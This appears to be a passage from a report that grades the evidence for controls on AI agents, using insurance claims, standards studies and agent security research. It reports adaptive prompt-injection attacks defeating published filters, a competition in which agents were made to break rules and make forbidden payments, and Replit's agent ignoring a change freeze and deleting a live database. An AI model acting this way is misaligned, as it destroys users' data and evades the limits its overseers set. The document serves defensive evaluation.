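Other standards have weaker results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used ISO 9001, a standard for quality management rather than safety, to study the other effects of adopting a formal system. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

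*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American plants and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. A later comparison found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified plants. Only the certified plants that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. An average over all certified plants can therefore hide a standard's benefits, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how well a supplier has implemented the standard.

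ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly work as well as the safety standard, because both require a company to look for risks, assign responsibility and correct failures. But American law requires most factories to record injuries, so a safety manager will find out if their measures aren't working. The invoice company would have to choose to count its bad payments to have a similar figure to improve.

### When a bad year improves the controls

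Selection can also make an effective control look useless if organisations adopt it after an incident. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same organisations repeatedly, with 521 businesses and 273 charities in the latest round. Organisations that had an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved on all five Cyber Essentials controls by their next interview. Those with only minor incidents showed no clear change.

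A survey that records controls and past incidents at the same time provides very little evidence about whether the controls work, because companies may add controls after an incident. For example, a company that loses $9,000 to split invoices will probably add a daily limit the following week. In a survey of invoice agents a month later, companies with daily limits would have lost more money than companies without them.

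### Insurance claims, control by control

Insurers have better data because they see which customers claim. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matches customers' answers to a security questionnaire with American cyber claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the company divides the chance of a claim or incident among organisations without it by the chance among organisations with it. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or incident. Marsh McLennan advises companies on buying cyber insurance, so it has reason to want accurate figures, but also to make security advice look valuable.

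| Control | Ratio | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings and restores them | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Security monitoring with alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of fixing high-severity software flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

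The top result depends on the 4% of organisations that lacked the control. They were probably behind in many other ways too, so the ratio also reflects the effects of those other weaknesses, not just the missing control. The last two rows look odd for a similar reason. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so fixing them quickly ought to matter at least as much. But only a very diligent organisation tries to fix both within a week, and its diligence presumably helps in other ways.

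Marsh McLennan acknowledges that it analyzed each control separately and that the ratios can't be multiplied together, so having the top two controls doesn't make a company 16 times safer.

Multi-factor authentication, which insurers had long asked for, had surprisingly little effect on its own. Organisations that required it only for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning they were slightly more likely to claim. Those that also required it for all remote access and for their most sensitive systems had a ratio of 1.44, meaning they were less likely to claim. A control that covers only some of the ways into a system leaves the others open. A payment limit would have the same weakness if the invoice agent could avoid it by using the bank's website.

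Later figures in Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) again link more thorough use of a control to a lower risk of a breach. Each additional 25% of computers covered by software that detects attacks went with a 10% lower chance of a breach. According to the release, organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are also 13% less likely to have a serious one. Rehearsals teach people what to do after a breach, so they shouldn't directly prevent one. Marsh explains the link by saying that planning encourages good habits and stronger controls, but organisations that already have good habits may simply be more likely to hold rehearsals.

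Despite these problems, the claims data supports one idea that would be easy to apply to agents. The control at the top of the table defines a secure setting and restores it when somebody changes it. The invoice company could do the same with its daily limit, so that if an engineer switched it off during a busy week, it would be back on the next morning.

### What tests of agent controls have found

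Consultancies recommend human approval more than any other control. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Users may be approving carelessly, but the rate doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless. If ten of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, the 70 that users refuse could include all ten or none of them. The useful number is the share of dangerous requests that users refuse, which can't be calculated from the approval rate.

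A company can give approvers a better chance by asking them less often. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic says that confining the agent to certain files and network connections cut approval requests by 84% within the company. Anthropic also built a classifier, a model that decides on some requests in place of the user. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, which is too many for it to be the only check on payments. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in making it less tiresome to use, though it also published the unflattering 17% figure.

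*Prompt-injection filters* try to detect instructions hidden in material such as an invoice. Their makers often report excellent results, but the filters may do worse against an attacker who has studied them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and similar attacks. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

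A filter may still stop a fraudster who sends the same email to 10,000 companies, and most fraud against small companies is probably like this. But when a vendor claims that its filter blocks 99% of attacks, that figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, and a fraudster who wants one particular company's money can keep trying new ones.

Limiting what the agent can do has held up better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. One model plans the work using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted emails and documents but can't call any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against the company's rules before every action.

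CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a simulated office with guaranteed protection against the attacks its rules covered, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. For the invoice agent, a rule might require the account number on a payment to come from the company's own supplier file. A forged email giving new bank details then couldn't change where the money went. But the guarantee covers only what the rules check, so if a clerk has already added a fake supplier to the file, CaMeL will pay it.

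Logs are harder to evaluate because they don't stop anything by themselves. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) illustrates this with a finance agent that prepares a $75,000 payment. A log can prove afterwards that the payment went out, but not that anything would have held it back until someone approved it. Sure proposes that the system issue a receipt before each important action, recording the authority, the rule and the result of the check, and that testers replay the action under changed conditions to see whether the result changes. The design is sensible, but the paper gives no data on whether companies that use it have fewer losses.

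Even a complete log may not reveal what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models the logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases, but the step that went wrong in only 14.2%. Newer models would presumably do better, and a single invoice agent is easier to follow than a team of agents. Still, a company that plans to have software read its logs should first test the software on a few known failures. The claims data also suggests that monitoring helps when it comes with alerts, but many agent logs are simply stored until an auditor asks for them.

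Testing before launch finds problems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3%, succeeded, and some led to forbidden financial transactions. At that rate, a company that tried one attack on its agent would most likely see the attack fail. But if each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

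Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current ones may be very different. The lesson about the number of attempts still applies. A test prevents losses only if someone acts on the results. The competition measured how easily agents fail, but there is no comparable measurement of how often companies fix the failures they find or delay a launch because of them.

### Three incidents

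Incidents are useful evidence because they show which control would have mattered. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the freeze on changes was only an instruction, which the agent ignored. The missing control was the separation of development systems from live ones, a long-standing practice that ISO 27001 lists among its reference controls. ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific control for it, so a company certified to that standard would have had to identify the risk itself.

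Separation would have prevented the deletion, and Replit's chief executive announced soon afterwards that the company was introducing it automatically. Requiring approval before any deletion would probably have worked too, since the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing and was unlikely to agree. A log would only have recorded the loss. In the end, the user avoided a lasting loss because the data could be restored.

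In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The company said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

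Most agent frameworks would not have helped here, because they cover the agents a company runs, and these agents belonged to someone else. Anthropic couldn't have put them in a register or required approval for their actions. The relevant controls are ordinary security ones, such as checking suppliers' software and limiting what it can reach. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but that standard is about managing AI and includes little on the security of payroll or messaging software. A yearly audit would not have helped, because the intrusion took half a day. Tighter permissions would probably have reduced what the intruders could see, though the public account is too brief to show whether they would have kept the intruders out.

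The Australian Signals Directorate described a smaller case, in which an assistant booked gym classes too early and removed a stranger from a waiting list. An approval step might have helped if the request had mentioned the stranger, but the user would have approved a request that said only "Book this class?"

The surest control would have been in the gym's booking system, which should have refused an early reservation and prevented one customer from changing another's place in the queue. A certificate for the assistant wouldn't normally cover that software, and if the software had its own certificate, it might well have been issued before anyone worried about customers using agents. The invoice company's agent also deals with outside systems, those of its suppliers, and the company can't assume they will refuse improper requests.

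### How strong the evidence is

The table's top grade requires a trial in which a control reduced real losses from agents, and no control has had such a trial. "Moderate" means a controlled test on agents agrees with data from elsewhere. "Limited" means the evidence is indirect or covers only part of the question.

| Control | Evidence on agents | Nearest evidence elsewhere | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
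| Least privilege, enforced by ordinary software | CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with guaranteed protection, against 84% without a defence | Organisations without management of administrator rights were 2.9 times as likely to claim | Moderate |
| Pre-release testing | Reliably finds failures if testers try many times | None on how often companies fix what they find | Limited |
| Logging and monitoring | Models found the faulty step in 14.2% of logs | Organisations without monitoring and alerts were 2.2 times as likely to claim | Limited; better for alerts than for stored logs |
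| Human approval | Users approved 93% of requests; the share of dangerous ones they caught is unknown | None in the studies above | Limited |
| Shutdown and response drills | None | 13% fewer serious breaches, probably in part because careful organisations hold drills | Limited |
| Prompt-injection filters | Adapted attacks beat most of 12 defences more than 90% of the time | None needed | Moderate, against relying on them alone |
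| Daily payment limit | No field data, but the limit fixes the largest possible daily loss if the agent can't avoid it | None | Untested, though sound by arithmetic |
| Certified management system | None for ISO/IEC 42001 | 20% fewer injuries under OHSAS 18001; mixed results for security and pollution | Limited |
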